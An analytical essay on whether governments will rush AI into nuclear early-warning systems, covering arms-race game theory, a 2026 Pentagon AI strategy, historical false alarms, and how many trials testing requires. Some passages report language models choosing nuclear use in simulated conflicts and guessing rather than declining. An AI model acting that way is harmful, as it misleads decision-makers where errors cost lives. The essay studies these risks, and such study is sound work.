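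Now suppose that fielding early against a rival who tests is worth only 2.5, because the untested system might raise a false alarm and cause the war it was meant to deter. If B tests, A now prefers to test as well (3 against 2.5). If B fields early, A still prefers to do the same (2 against 1). It is therefore stable for both to test or for both to field early, and A's choice depends on what it expects B to do. A should test only if it thinks the chance that B is testing is above two-thirds. Reassuring A that B is testing can now change A's choice, which it could not do in the original version.

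The second version is closer to nuclear warning, where one side's false alarm endangers both. It probably still understates the danger, because it lowers only one of the payoffs. Suppose instead that each system fielded early, by either state, reduces both states' payoffs by 1.5 to account for expected harm. A's payoffs in the original table then become 2.5 if it alone fields early, −0.5 if only B does, and −1 if both do. In that case, A should test regardless of what B does.

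By that calculation, rushing an unreliable warning system into service is a mistake even for a selfish government. It might do so anyway because it doesn't know that the expected harm is 1.5. Testing would measure that harm, but without it, officials who are confident in their software will guess that the harm is small. If their guess is below 1, early fielding again comes out as the better choice in every case. The drawbacks of delay, meanwhile, are obvious to everyone involved.

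The prisoner's dilemma fits better where AI gives one side an advantage at the other's expense, for example by tracking mobile launchers or planning conventional strikes faster. Conventional and nuclear forces share many systems, so a race to adopt AI for conventional war could bring hastily fielded AI into nuclear command, even if every government would prefer to test its warning software first.

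### Speed as policy in Washington

The best public evidence of haste is the *Artificial Intelligence Strategy* of the Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense), a memorandum that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued on 9 January 2026. Hegseth wrote that military AI would be a race for the foreseeable future, and told the department to treat moving slowly as a bigger danger than "imperfect alignment".

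He did not define "alignment". In AI research, it means that a system does what its designers intended, including in situations they didn't foresee. The word could also mean agreement between offices, which would make the sentence a complaint about bureaucracy. The technical sense seems more likely in a document about AI models, and The Decoder's *The Pentagon's new AI playbook treats slow adoption as a bigger risk* uses that sense. The article also reports that the Navy, which operates America's missile submarines, has adopted the trade-off in its own AI strategy.

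Hegseth's orders follow from this ranking. He told the department's AI office to get the newest models to users within 30 days of public release, and made this a main criterion for buying them. He listed "test and evaluation and certification" among the areas where officials must eliminate "blockers", and set up a board that meets monthly and can waive any requirement not fixed by statute. Officials must measure deployment speed, usage, effect on the mission and "model objectivity", which in context means freedom from ideological tuning. The memorandum does not require anyone to measure how often the models are wrong.

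It is uncertain how far this reaches into nuclear command. The public text neither mentions nuclear weapons nor exempts them, though a classified annex may deal with them separately. Hegseth told every combatant command, including STRATCOM, to name at least three AI projects within 30 days and to appoint an officer in charge of integrating AI. One of his seven flagship projects is to develop AI agents for decision support "from campaign planning to kill chain execution" (the kill chain is the steps from finding a target to striking it). The board can also waive non-statutory rules, which include all the American commitments on AI in nuclear command except section 1638. It would be surprising if the board tried to waive the human-in-the-loop pledge itself, but it could more plausibly waive test requirements for a tool that feeds the warning centres.

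Some of the impatience predates Hegseth. Defense One's *Grok is in, ethics are out in Pentagon's new AI-acceleration strategy* (2026) counts his strategy as the third of its kind in four years. In June 2026, Trump's memorandum NSPM-11 extended the push for faster adoption to the national security agencies generally. Adoption has been fast in everyday work. According to The Decoder, the Pentagon's chatbot platform went from 80,000 users at its launch in December 2025 to 1.5 million a day six months later.

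As the department sped up, it had fewer people to check the results. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered deep cuts to the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, which oversees the armed services' tests of new weapons under realistic conditions. His stated reason was that the office had "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" that got in the way of fielding the best systems quickly, as quoted in Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025). CBS News reported in *Layoffs loom at Pentagon-funded think tank after Hegseth slashes weapons-testing office* that the Pentagon also terminated all the work that the Institute for Defense Analyses, a government-funded research centre, was doing for the office.

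The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, followed up a year later with *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026). It reports that the office's authorised civilian posts fell from 89 in May 2025 to 30 in June, then recovered to 45 by January 2026. The team for space and strategic warfare, probably the one closest to nuclear command, went from 14 to 3, then back to 9. The number of programmes under the office's oversight fell from 265 to 173 in a year, for several reasons besides the staff cuts. GAO found that the remaining staff had more work than they could handle and lacked the expertise to oversee some programmes. It's not public whether any nuclear command programme lost its oversight. The cuts began before the AI strategy and affected oversight of tanks and ships as much as software.

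### The dispute with Anthropic

Hegseth's strategy also required that, within 180 days, every contract for AI services allow "any lawful use." Anthropic would not give up its bans on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. Its model Claude was among the few advanced models available on classified networks.

The argument became heated over a hypothetical missile attack. *Pentagon's Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks* (Albergotti, 2026) reported that Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, whether the company would let Claude help to stop hypersonic missiles heading for the United States. According to people close to the administration, Amodei replied that the Pentagon should check with Anthropic during the attack. The company called this "patently false" and said that every version of its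 proposed contract had allowed missile defence. *The hypothetical nuclear attack that escalated the Pentagon's showdown with Anthropic* (Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026) describes an intercontinental missile instead of hypersonic ones and places the meeting in January instead of December. Both versions concern shooting missiles down, not launching them. The Inquirer also quotes a senior defence official who told the Washington Post that a human would stay in the loop on all decisions to use nuclear weapons and that no policy to hand them to AI was under consideration.

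Hegseth gave Anthropic until 27 February to accept the Pentagon's terms. Amodei refused, arguing that current AI was not reliable enough to run weapons without endangering troops and civilians. Trump then told federal agencies to stop using the company's products, and the Pentagon labelled it a supply chain risk. Fortune's *Judge: Pentagon punished Anthropic for 'arrogance'* (2026) reports that on 27 August Judge Rita Lin found that the government had illegally punished Anthropic for its criticism. On 25 September, however, an appeals court upheld a separate designation under a different rule, with one dissent, finding "ample support" for it. Anthropic was weighing its options, according to Stanciuc's *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (2026).

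A supplier's refusal was one of the few outside checks on using a model before it was ready, and allowing "any lawful use" removes that check. Michael reasonably argues for the Pentagon that an elected government, not a private firm, should have the last word on how the military uses its tools, and a commander can't stop to get a supplier's permission during missile defence. But it isn't clear that the Pentagon can do the checking instead. At a hearing in July, Justice Department lawyers argued that AI models are "so staggeringly enormous and opaque" that the Pentagon cannot evaluate them as it would a piece of hardware. They said this to justify excluding Claude, but it is equally true of any model that Hegseth wants in service 30 days after release.

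### The case for using AI anyway

Slow adoption has drawbacks too, and a warning system that misses a real attack or exhausts its analysts is also unreliable. Herbert Lin, a security scholar who puts avoiding catastrophic risk first, still sees benefits in using AI for planning and predictive maintenance. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, Lin (2025) recommends that governments manage the dangers by limiting their own use of AI.

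*AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons* (Peters, 2026) proposes using AI closer to the president's decision. Robert Peters, who directs national security research at the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, agrees that humans must never hand over the decision to use nuclear weapons. But he wants language models and other AI to help planners predict how an enemy would react to an attack. In his invented example, planners use a model built from profiles of China's leaders, their aims and both sides' forces to predict the response to an American conventional strike on a naval base on Hainan island. The model estimates a 68 percent chance of large conventional attacks on American bases in Guam and Japan, a 20 percent chance of no response, a 10 percent chance of a nuclear strike on Guam and a 2 percent chance of one on Hawaii. Commanders would treat this result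 as one input among several. Peters concludes that if AI can predict such reactions better than people can, it is irresponsible not to use it.

The conclusion holds only if the model's forecasts are accurate, which nobody can check. Forecasters of elections or the weather can compare thousands of predictions with results, but no nuclear power has ever answered a conventional attack on its soil with a nuclear strike, so nobody can tell whether 2 percent should have been 0.2 or 20. Human advisers have the same problem, but they are less likely to offer a figure that looks like a measurement, and a president with only minutes to decide may find "68 percent" more persuasive than "probably". Peters himself mentions a King's College London study in which AI models used nuclear weapons in 95 percent of simulated conflicts. Models could still be useful as forecasters, since choosing a move in a game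 is a different task from predicting someone else's, but the study suggests that planners would need to know a good deal about a model before asking it which strike was least likely to escalate. His proposal is most persuasive for peacetime planning, when staff have weeks to question the output.

### When unreliability is useful

All the motives so far assume that a government wants its system to work but is unwilling to wait. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Delegating Destruction*, describe a government that might gain from a system others don't trust. A nuclear threat against another nuclear power is hard to believe, because carrying it out would be suicidal. Strategists compare such a confrontation to a game of chicken, in which a driver can win by visibly throwing away the steering wheel. A leader who hands the launch decision to a computer similarly gives up the chance to back down,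 which should make the threat easier to believe.

Schwartz and Horowitz tested the idea with survey experiments in Britain. Respondents read about a Russian invasion of Estonia in 2030, in which Vladimir Putin threatens to fire at least one nuclear weapon at NATO targets if the alliance uses missiles or strike aircraft against his troops. In one version, Putin keeps control of the decision. In the other, an AI system launches automatically when Russian sensors detect a NATO attack. In both versions, British and American intelligence have confirmed the order.

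The first study, in September 2023, had 800 members of the public, each of whom read one version. Those who read about the automated threat put the chance of Russian nuclear use about 12 percentage points higher than the other group did, and the risk of an accidental launch about 13 points higher. They were also less willing to defy Putin, and 20 percent strongly opposed defying him, compared with 10.9 percent of the other group.

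In the second study, run in February 2024 with about 1,060 participants, the researchers removed a sentence saying that a computer rather than Putin would make the final decision. The automated threat was again more credible, but its effect on willingness to back down was no longer statistically significant.

The third study, in October 2024, had 117 members of Parliament read both versions. Support for defying Putin was about nine points lower under the automated threat. Yet the MPs put the chance of Russian nuclear use at about 39 percent under both threats, and saw no greater risk of accident from the automated one. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs may have been less sure of their estimate for the automated system, or may have thought that backing down from an unprecedented threat would be easier to explain to voters.

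The results for the public and the MPs thus support different parts of the theory. In their August commentary, Schwartz and Horowitz write that automated threats were more credible and made respondents more willing to back down, but the results in their journal article are less clear-cut. The design also gives the threatening side confirmation from its enemies' intelligence services that the machine is switched on, which it would struggle to get in practice. An MP who reads both versions can also guess what the researchers are comparing. Even so, the finding about accidents is troubling, because fear that the system will malfunction may add to the pressure on the target. A government that wanted such a system for blackmail would therefore have less reason to make it reliable, or at least to let others see that it was, although an accident would endanger that government too. Schwartz and Horowitz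 do not recommend that any state build such a system.

### How strong are the objections?

Nuclear organisations are conservative, which is the best reason to doubt that they will rush. Scharre and Depp noted that the Pentagon has moved slowly on nuclear AI. Some even complain that the department as a whole is too slow. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Is the Pentagon Slowing Artificial Intelligence Adoption?* warns that treating AI as something that needs more research will delay useful work on contracts and maintenance. Nearly all the evidence of haste described above comes from the wider Pentagon, and no public source shows that anyone has put an inadequately tested learned model into the American warning chain.

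Caution in the nuclear commands protects only the systems they control. The commands share sensors, networks and intelligence with the rest of the military, where the new rules on speed apply in full. Caution can also cause problems later, because an organisation that puts off modernising for decades eventually has to replace many systems at once, under a deadline.

A second objection is that no leader would give up control of nuclear weapons. History mostly supports this. Even Perimeter, as Schwartz and Horowitz describe it, passed launch authority to an officer in a bunker and not to a computer. Some disagree with keeping humans in control, including the American analysts Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, who have argued since 2019 that the United States needs its own "dead hand", and North Korea's law already provides for an automatic strike. Still, a fully automated launch system seems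 unlikely in most nuclear-armed states. But Rautenbach's claim requires only imperfect software in warning or decision support, where officials openly want AI. Paul Dean of the Nuclear Threat Initiative, quoted in The Philadelphia Inquirer, says the important question is how far AI will influence the human decision.

Other critics object to the term "arms race", which describes rivals building up countable weapons in response to each other. AI is a general technology that private companies develop mostly for civilian customers, and there is little public evidence that China or Russia is hurrying it into nuclear command. These critics are right about the facts, which are a good argument against the harsher version of the two-state game. The facts are less reassuring about how governments will behave, because governments act on what they believe. In his strategy, Hegseth uses the words "AI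 arms race" and tells the whole department to behave accordingly. Chinese and Russian analysts can read it too. If their governments would test their own systems only when fairly sure that Washington was testing, the strategy's declaration that speed matters more than alignment gives them a reason not to test.

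## What happened when earlier warning systems were fielded before they were ready?

Governments have fielded warning systems under pressure from rivals since the 1950s, so we can check Rautenbach's prediction against what they did. There is good evidence that rivalry led governments to field some systems early. It is harder to show that haste caused the false alarms that followed, and the best-documented alarms, at NORAD in 1979 and 1980, came from a computer system that was years late.

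### Racing Sputnik

In June 1955 the US Air Force proposed the Ballistic Missile Early Warning System (BMEWS), a chain of three giant radar sites to detect Soviet missiles coming over the Arctic. It shelved the idea because of the cost, about $1.3 billion, but revived it within weeks of the Soviet Union launching Sputnik in October 1957. *History of BMEWS, 1957-1964*, an official Air Force history by Ray, reports that intelligence analysts expected the Soviet Union to be able to launch 100 intercontinental missiles by 1960. The Soviet Union had only a handful by then.

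The first site was at Thule in Greenland, where construction sometimes went ahead while the equipment was still being developed. Each scanning radar sent out two fan-shaped beams, at 3.5 and 7 degrees above the horizon. When an object rose through both, the computer could estimate its path and where it would land. A separate tracking radar was supposed to lock on to the object, refine the prediction and reduce false alarms. But the Pentagon had capped the budget, so Thule entered service around 30 September 1960 with four scanning radars and no tracker. The Air Force had approved a tracker for the site only that August, and builders finished it in July 1961. Final calibration and many of the tests had also not been done when Thule entered service, and NORAD's historical summary dates fully automatic operation to 31 January 1961.

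On 5 October 1960, within a week of the opening, the rising moon reflected the radar's signals. It crossed the lower beam and, 20 minutes later, the upper one. NORAD's displays went to alarm level five, the highest at the time. The staff treated it as a false alarm because the computer did not predict any impacts. Engineers then made a permanent change that kept the moon's reflections out of the computer.

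Later accounts are more dramatic. *The Moon and Nuclear War* (Wright, 2015) describes a warning, with 99.9 percent certainty, of a massive attack, and Time's *Reaching for the Moon* describes bombers poised on the runways. In *BMEWS*, a technician recalls that the doors of NORAD's Cheyenne Mountain bunker stayed locked for hours, but the bunker did not open until 1966. Ray, an Air Force historian, mentions none of this. He had reasons to play the incident down, but he was working from documents of the time.

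Commanders knew that Thule lacked a tracking radar meant to reduce false alarms. It is less clear that a tracker would have prevented this alarm, since engineers eventually fixed the problem by changing the existing equipment. More design time might not have helped either, because the 1957 requirements, as Ray summarises them, called for rejecting false alarms from meteors and atmospheric effects but did not mention the moon. A month's trial before the site went live would almost certainly have helped, because it would have included a moonrise. Instead, the engineers discovered only after the site was in service that the moon, vehicles driving near the antennas, maintenance equipment, and orbiting satellites and their debris could all cause false alarms. They fixed these problems one by one until July 1961.

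The Distant Early Warning Line, an older chain of Arctic radars built to detect bombers, had similar problems. The Air Force took it over in August 1957 and ran its first major test from May to September 1958. *The Evolution of U.S. Strategic Command and Control and Warning, 1945-1972* (Wainstein, Cremeans and colleagues, 1975) reports that the main search radars detected all 73 test flights. But their automatic alarms went off some 9,750 times, and operators judged only 14 percent of the alarms genuine. The alarm on a second type of radar produced as many as four false alarms a minute, and its operators lost confidence in it.

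Wainstein and colleagues also concluded that the Soviet threat clearly caused the first burst of American spending on air defence, after October 1953, but that budget cuts, harsh Arctic conditions and a lack of political support soon influenced decisions too. The combination of threat and tight budgets also explains Thule well. Fear of Soviet missiles set the timetable, and the tracking radar was dropped because of a spending limit.

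### Oko and Perimeter

The Soviet Union's first early-warning satellites, called Oko, entered full service in 1982, more than a decade after the Americans began launching theirs. Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty at the control centre outside Moscow when the system reported that the United States had launched five missiles. *The Algorithm and the Bomb* (Nazir and Imtiaz, 2026) describes the alert as having the system's highest confidence level and says that protocol required Petrov to report it at once. He told headquarters that the system had malfunctioned.

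The satellites observed American missile fields at a shallow angle, so that a rocket's exhaust would stand out against dark space instead of the bright Earth. That night the sun, some high clouds and a satellite lined up so that reflected sunlight resembled exhaust. Petrov reasoned that nobody would start a nuclear war with only five missiles. He also thought the system was too new to trust, and the ground radars showed nothing. Soviet engineers later reduced the problem by checking the data against data from a satellite in a different orbit.

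Petrov said in interviews years later that the authorities had rushed Oko into service while it still had faults. He had worked on the system and was in a good position to know, but he was speaking as the hero of the story, and Russia has not published an audit like the American ones that could confirm his account. Haste is therefore probable but not documented. It is also uncertain what would have happened if Petrov had passed on the warning. Nazir and Imtiaz call a retaliatory strike "almost certain" in that case, which is too strong, because Petrov had no authority to launch a strike and his superiors could have noticed that the radars showed no missiles. But he spared them a decision that they would have had to make in minutes, at one of the tensest moments of the Cold War.

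Fear of an American first strike also led the Soviet Union to build Perimeter, which it put into service in the mid-1980s. The National Security Archive's *False Warnings of Soviet Missile Attacks during 1979-80 Led to Alert Actions* (2012) describes the system as semi-automatic. If it detected nuclear explosions and had lost contact with the leadership, among other conditions, a few officers in a deep bunker could launch rockets that would transmit firing orders to the missiles in their silos. By most accounts, the leadership had considered and rejected a version with no officers in the bunker.

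Perimeter shows that a frightened government may automate more, but there is no reliable public account of the system's defects or false activations, so it doesn't show whether such a government will accept faulty equipment.

### Patriot in 2003

Unlike the other errors, those of the Patriot air defence system in Iraq were not caught in time. Patriot's software classifies objects on radar and can launch interceptors automatically, which makes it useful against ballistic missiles that arrive within minutes. On 23 March 2003, a few days into the war, an American battery shot down a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait and killed both crew members. The software had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, and the battery's crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. On 2 April, Patriot missiles destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 and killed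 the pilot after the system mistook the aircraft for a ballistic missile.

A British board of inquiry found several causes for the loss of the Tornado. The software's criteria for identifying an anti-radiation missile covered weapons from all over the world, which made them broader than the Iraqi threat required. The aircraft's identification equipment, which should have marked it as friendly, had probably failed. The battery had gone to war while its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so its crew could not see the wider picture of the airspace.

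The missing equipment is clear evidence of haste, though the pressure came from a war rather than an arms race. The identification problem was older. In 2005 the Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, noted that the identification equipment had performed poorly in many training exercises and was puzzled that nobody had fixed it. The board recommended giving operators more control over the system, which had been largely automatic. The military had already had years to solve the identification problem, so postponing the deployment would have helped only if someone had used the extra time to solve it.

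### Late, underfunded and live at NORAD

The computers behind the most famous American false alarms came from a delayed project. NORAD began planning to replace its missile-warning computers in 1966, but in 1970 the Air Force and the Joint Chiefs of Staff ordered it to use the standard machines they were buying for commands around the world. NORAD had correctly concluded that these would be inadequate (GAO 1981). They lacked capacity and had not been designed to process data as it arrived. GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981) reports that NORAD had to postpone 49 missile-warning requirements indefinitely. Eight contractors and four Air Force contract offices shared the work, and the project ran $80 million to $100 million over budget.

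According to GAO's timetable, the new system was operating by about September 1979, but its testing would not finish until November 1981. Programmers therefore had to test software on computers that were also being used to detect Soviet missiles. NORAD had seen the danger and asked for a separate test computer, but was refused "because of 'lack of funds'", its officers later told Senator Gary Hart.

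On 9 November 1979, data simulating a mass Soviet attack leaked from a software test into the live warning displays. Ten fighters took off, as did the aircraft from which the president would command a nuclear war, though the president was not aboard. Officers checked the original satellite and radar data within minutes, found no sign of an attack and cancelled the alert, according to PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age*. PBS also repeats the popular explanation that somebody loaded a training tape by mistake, which the National Security Archive calls a distortion. NORAD's commander later admitted that his staff could not reproduce exactly what had gone wrong. Afterwards, the Air Force spent $16 million on a test facility separate from the live system.

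Sources disagree about when Zbigniew Brzezinski, Jimmy Carter's national security adviser, received a call at three in the morning reporting first 250 and then 2,200 Soviet missiles. He was a minute away from phoning the president when a third call cancelled the alarm. The National Security Archive, following the memoirs of Robert Gates, dates this to November 1979, while others date it to 3 June 1980. The later date fits well, because that alarm began at about 2:26 a.m. in Washington and the screens showed first 200 and then 2,020 missiles.

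In 1980, NORAD checked its lines by continuously sending the other command posts a message in the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros in place of the number of missiles. That June, a 46-cent chip failed and began replacing some of the zeros with twos at random. The screens at Strategic Air Command, which controlled the bombers, showed two submarine-launched missiles and, 18 seconds later, 200. The duty controller there sent the bomber crews to their aircraft to start the engines.

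*Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), a Senate report, explains how staff recognised that the warning was false. The satellites and radars showed nothing, the numbers followed no sensible pattern, and command posts were seeing different figures. NORAD could not see what it was sending out. Even so, the episode lasted about half an hour, and the Pacific Command's airborne command post took off after NORAD had judged the warning false. Three days later, engineers deliberately reproduced the fault, and Strategic Air Command sent its crews to the bombers again.

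NORAD then changed the line-check message so that it no longer resembled an attack warning, installed a display of its outgoing messages and added software to check them. Strategic Air Command told its duty officers to compare NORAD's reports with the data they received directly from the sensors before alerting the crews. GAO's *Tactical Warning and Attack Assessment System*, testimony to Congress from the mid-1980s, reported that the false events had continued despite these changes. In 1991, GAO found that the Air Force was again postponing requirements, this time for newer NORAD computers, to keep to its short-term budget and schedule.

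Competition with the Soviet Union explains why the United States wanted minute-by-minute warning, but it does not explain these failures. GAO blamed the false alarms on faulty procedures and on software with too few checks, and found no link to the rules for buying computers. Hart and Barry Goldwater also found no sign that management problems had caused the alarms, but they worried more about how long the system had taken. NORAD conceived it in 1968 and began using it in 1979, and the senators wanted an exemption from rules that also governed the purchase of payroll computers. The chip failure was an ordinary fault. The 1979 alarm is closer to what Rautenbach predicted, because the military relied on an unfinished system that it knew was inadequate, but it did so to save money and because of a poor decision about standardisation.

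### Are such accidents inevitable?

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some systems will have serious accidents however well people run them. These systems are both complex and tightly coupled. In a complex system, parts affect each other in ways that the designers did not foresee and the operators cannot see. In a tightly coupled system, one step follows another too quickly for anyone to intervene. When a system has both properties, small faults will eventually combine into a large one. Perrow called such accidents normal because they result from the design, even if they are rare. Adding safeguards does not necessarily help, because every safeguard is another part that can interact with the rest.

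The June 1980 alarm fits this description closely. NORAD sent the line-check messages to make the system more reliable, but they made it possible for a broken chip to trigger a false attack warning. The effort to find the fault then caused a second alarm. The flight of the Pacific command post shows tight coupling, because the procedure continued after people had determined it was unnecessary.

At about the same time, Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin at Berkeley were studying organisations that seemed to run dangerous systems with remarkably few accidents, including aircraft carriers and air traffic control. They thought organisations could do this if leaders put safety first, people as well as equipment had backups, those closest to a problem could act on it, and the organisation trained constantly and learned from small mistakes. The US Navy's submarine safety programme,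 SUBSAFE, is a well-known example. Hart and Goldwater took a similar view when they wrote that in 1980 "the total system worked properly", because people had correctly judged what the machines got wrong.

Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, compared the two theories in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), using the history of American nuclear weapons, and mostly sided with Perrow. According to the National Security Archive's summary, he criticised officials for blaming the alarms of 1979 and 1980 on a cheap chip or a careless individual instead of the design of the command system, and so persuading themselves that the system was safer than it was. If so, the learning on which the Berkeley group relied was weak where it mattered most. Sagan also argued that the alarms could have had worse consequences if they had coincided with Soviet missile tests or a political crisis.

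Perrow's critics object that his theory is hard to disprove. An accident confirms it, a long period without one can mean that the accident is still to come, and there is no agreed way to measure complexity or coupling. The Berkeley group's theory has a different weakness when applied to nuclear warning. A carrier's crew launches and lands aircraft every day and soon finds out about its mistakes. Warning crews get plenty of practice at dismissing false alarms but have never had to recognise a real attack, so a crew that became too quick to dismiss alarms would have the same record as a good one.

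Officers at NORAD stopped the alarms by comparing suspicious displays with separate sensor data, which is compatible with both theories. If software merges those data, officers can make the same comparison only if they can still easily access the originals.

### How much can so few cases tell us?

The cases described here are well known because something went wrong. Systems that governments rushed into service and that then worked have prompted fewer investigations, so we cannot calculate how often haste leads to failure. We also don't know how many faults went unrecorded. Before June 1980, NORAD kept no records of false messages caused by its own equipment, and its spokesmen could only estimate that there were two or three a year. The National Security Archive's *New Information on False Missile Alerts and Threat Assessment Conference Calls, 1977-1980* is an example of the material still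 emerging from archives. Almost all the public evidence is American. The Soviet record consists largely of memoirs and interviews, and there is hardly any evidence on China, India, Pakistan or North Korea.

Survivorship bias is a deeper problem. Every recorded alarm ended without nuclear use, but if one had not, there might be no historians to write about it. Even without that bias, the safe outcomes would prove little. Suppose the alarms of October 1960, November 1979, 3 June 1980, 6 June 1980 and September 1983 were five independent trials, although the two in June had the same cause. If each had a 45 percent chance of ending in a nuclear launch, all five would still end safely about one time in twenty (0.55⁵ ≈ 0.05). Nobody who has studied the incidents thinks the risk was anywhere near that high, since NORAD staff were sceptical almost from the start and had several further checks. But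 that confidence comes from knowing how the alarms unfolded, and very little of it comes from the number of times people got it right.

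## Can testing show that an AI system is reliable enough for nuclear warning?

Five alarms that ended safely are weak evidence that a sixth would, and a few successful tests are similarly weak evidence that new software is reliable. To show that a failure is very rare, a developer needs an enormous number of failure-free trials. The trials must also resemble the conditions in which the system will work, which is hard to ensure because nobody has ever observed a large nuclear attack.

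### How many trials?

Suppose that a system fails with probability *p* in each trial and that the trials are independent. The chance of getting through *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Testers who see no failures can rule out, with 95 percent confidence, any *p* that would have made such a clean record less than 5 percent likely. Setting (1 − *p*)ⁿ equal to 0.05 gives an upper limit of about

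*p* = 3/*n*,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. After 300 clean trials, the failure rate could still be 1 percent. It takes three million clean trials to show a rate below one in a million, and if a single trial fails, the testers need about 4.7 million.

Three million trials would take more than 8,000 years at one assessment a day. Testers can run simulated trials far faster, but these measure the failure rate in the simulation. That rate applies to the real world only if the simulation includes whatever would cause failures there. Designers can overlook such causes, as when the 1957 requirements for the Thule radar left out the moon.

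Strictly speaking, every change to the software also restarts the count of trials, because the earlier ones tested a different system. An engineer can often argue that a small patch to rule-based software leaves the rest untouched, but that argument is weaker for a deep-learning model, since retraining can alter any of its weights. An office that followed Hegseth's rule of fielding new models within 30 days of release could run many simulations in that time, but hardly any trials on live data.

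### What a clean record can hide

Learned systems are often brittle, meaning they fail on inputs slightly different from those in their training. Rautenbach describes graduate students in California who trained a system to win Atari games consistently, then made it fail by adding one or two random pixels to the screen. That experiment is at least seven years old, and today's models are far more capable, but small changes can still greatly alter their answers. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026), Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 advised a fictional country that was already beating a defenceless rival, and chose to launch a nuclear weapon in 40 percent of runs. When Touchent added an instruction to do all the analysis in English, which was already the language of the prompt, the figure rose to 93 percent.

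A warning centre would receive unfamiliar inputs, such as those from a new type of missile, a damaged sensor or an unusual military exercise. These are most likely in a crisis, when a mistake would do the most harm.

Language models also tend to guess when they should decline to answer. The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures how often a model gives a wrong answer instead of declining, as a share of the questions it fails to answer correctly. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports that in November tests OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra guessed on 59 percent of such questions, although only one other model scored higher on factual knowledge. In October the firm had measured 50 percent for Claude Opus 5.5, 11 percent for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4 percent for Gemini 4 Argon. The low figures show that developers can greatly reduce guessing. But the questions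 test general knowledge, and a low rate on them does not guarantee a low rate on radar tracks or intelligence reports. Image classifiers can have a similar fault. If the only possible outputs are "missile" and "not missile", the software cannot report that an image is unlike anything in its training data.

Opacity makes AI systems harder to test. When engineers can read a program's rules, they can reason about cases they haven't tried. They generally can't do that with the weights of a deep-learning model, so testers depend more heavily on trials. A language model can write out its reasons, but Touchent could not establish that those reasons drive the decision, since the model generates both together.

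The training data are another weak point. Militaries have extensive records of launches of older ballistic missiles, as Rautenbach notes, but may have to simulate newer, rarely tested ones. Every example of a large nuclear attack has to be invented. A model might learn the quirks of the simulator, or its designers' assumptions about how Russia would begin a war, and still score well in tests that use the same simulator. It can also learn the prejudices of the people who label the data. Rautenbach compares this to a hiring tool at Amazon, which learned from past résumés to favour men. If analysts habitually rated routine Russian exercises as threatening, a model trained on their labels could do the same.

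An adversary makes the 3/*n* rule much less useful, because the rule assumes that failures come up at random and an adversary looks for them. A system could pass three million ordinary trials and still fail every time on a pattern of decoys that an adversary has discovered. An enemy might want to hide a real attack, or a third country might want to cause a false alarm. Testers should hire specialists to attack the system first, but if the specialists find nothing in six months, that shows only that any weakness was too hard for those specialists to find in that time.

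Herbert Lin argues in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* that an AI system that merged all the early-warning data would almost certainly have taken the NORAD incident of November 1979 for a real attack. He relies on the training-tape story, in which only someone looking beyond the sensors could have known the attack was false. But the satellites and radars showed no attack. An AI system connected directly to them would have had nothing to report, while the false data would probably have fooled one that read the merged displays. So whether an AI system would have been fooled depends on where in the chain engineers connect it, and testing the software alone would not show this.

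Some parts of nuclear warning are easier to test. Lin recommends using AI where people can check its output against a clear ground truth. Recognising a rocket motor from its heat meets this condition, because missile tests and space launches supply real examples and the right answer soon becomes known. Judging whether a launch is the start of a nuclear attack is harder to test, because it depends on what another government intends. Good test results in recognising rocket motors are useful, but they are not evidence that a system can make this judgement.

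### How much is an alarm worth?

Even a very accurate system can raise alarms that are nearly always false, because real attacks are so rare. Bayes' rule gives the probability that an alarm is genuine. If *a* is the chance of an attack that day, *d* the chance that the system detects an attack, and *f* the chance of a false alarm on a day without one, then

P(attack, given an alarm) = *da* / (*da* + *f*(1 − *a*)).

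The figures in this example are illustrative and describe no real system. Suppose a warning system makes one assessment a day, detects 99 percent of attacks and raises a false alarm once in 10,000 assessments. If the chance of an attack on any given day is one in a million, 100 million days would include about 100 attacks. The system would detect 99 of them and raise about 10,000 false alarms, so about 1 percent of its alarms would be correct. If the daily chance of an attack rose to one in a thousand in a severe crisis, about 91 percent of its alarms would be correct.

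Dual phenomenology greatly improves these odds if the two sensors make their mistakes independently, because both would then give a false alarm on the same day only once in 100 million days. But if one AI system processes both feeds and has a fault that causes false alarms on both once in 100,000 assessments, this common-cause failure removes most of the benefit.

| Illustrative case | Chance of attack that day | Attacks detected, per 100 | False alarms in the same period | Chance that an alarm is right |
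|---|---|---|---|---|
| One sensor, quiet period | 1 in 1,000,000 | 99 | 10,000 | 1% |
| One sensor, severe crisis | 1 in 1,000 | 99 | 10 | 91% |
| Two independent sensors, quiet period | 1 in 1,000,000 | 98 | 1 | 99% |
| Two sensors with a shared AI fault, quiet period | 1 in 1,000,000 | 98 | 1,001 | 9% |

At one assessment a day, a shared fault of this kind would appear about once in 274 years, so nobody would find it in operating records. A double alarm in a quiet period would be more likely true than false only if the shared fault were rarer than about one in a million. Showing that would take about three million clean trials, by the 3/*n* rule.

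The fault could arise even if no single program merged the feeds. Two models trained on the same simulated attacks might make the same mistakes, and each could still pass its own tests. Engineers could lower the risk by keeping the old rule-based software for one sensor's data, or by having different teams build the two models from different data. They would still have to test whether the two systems make errors at the same time, separately from measuring how often each one fails.

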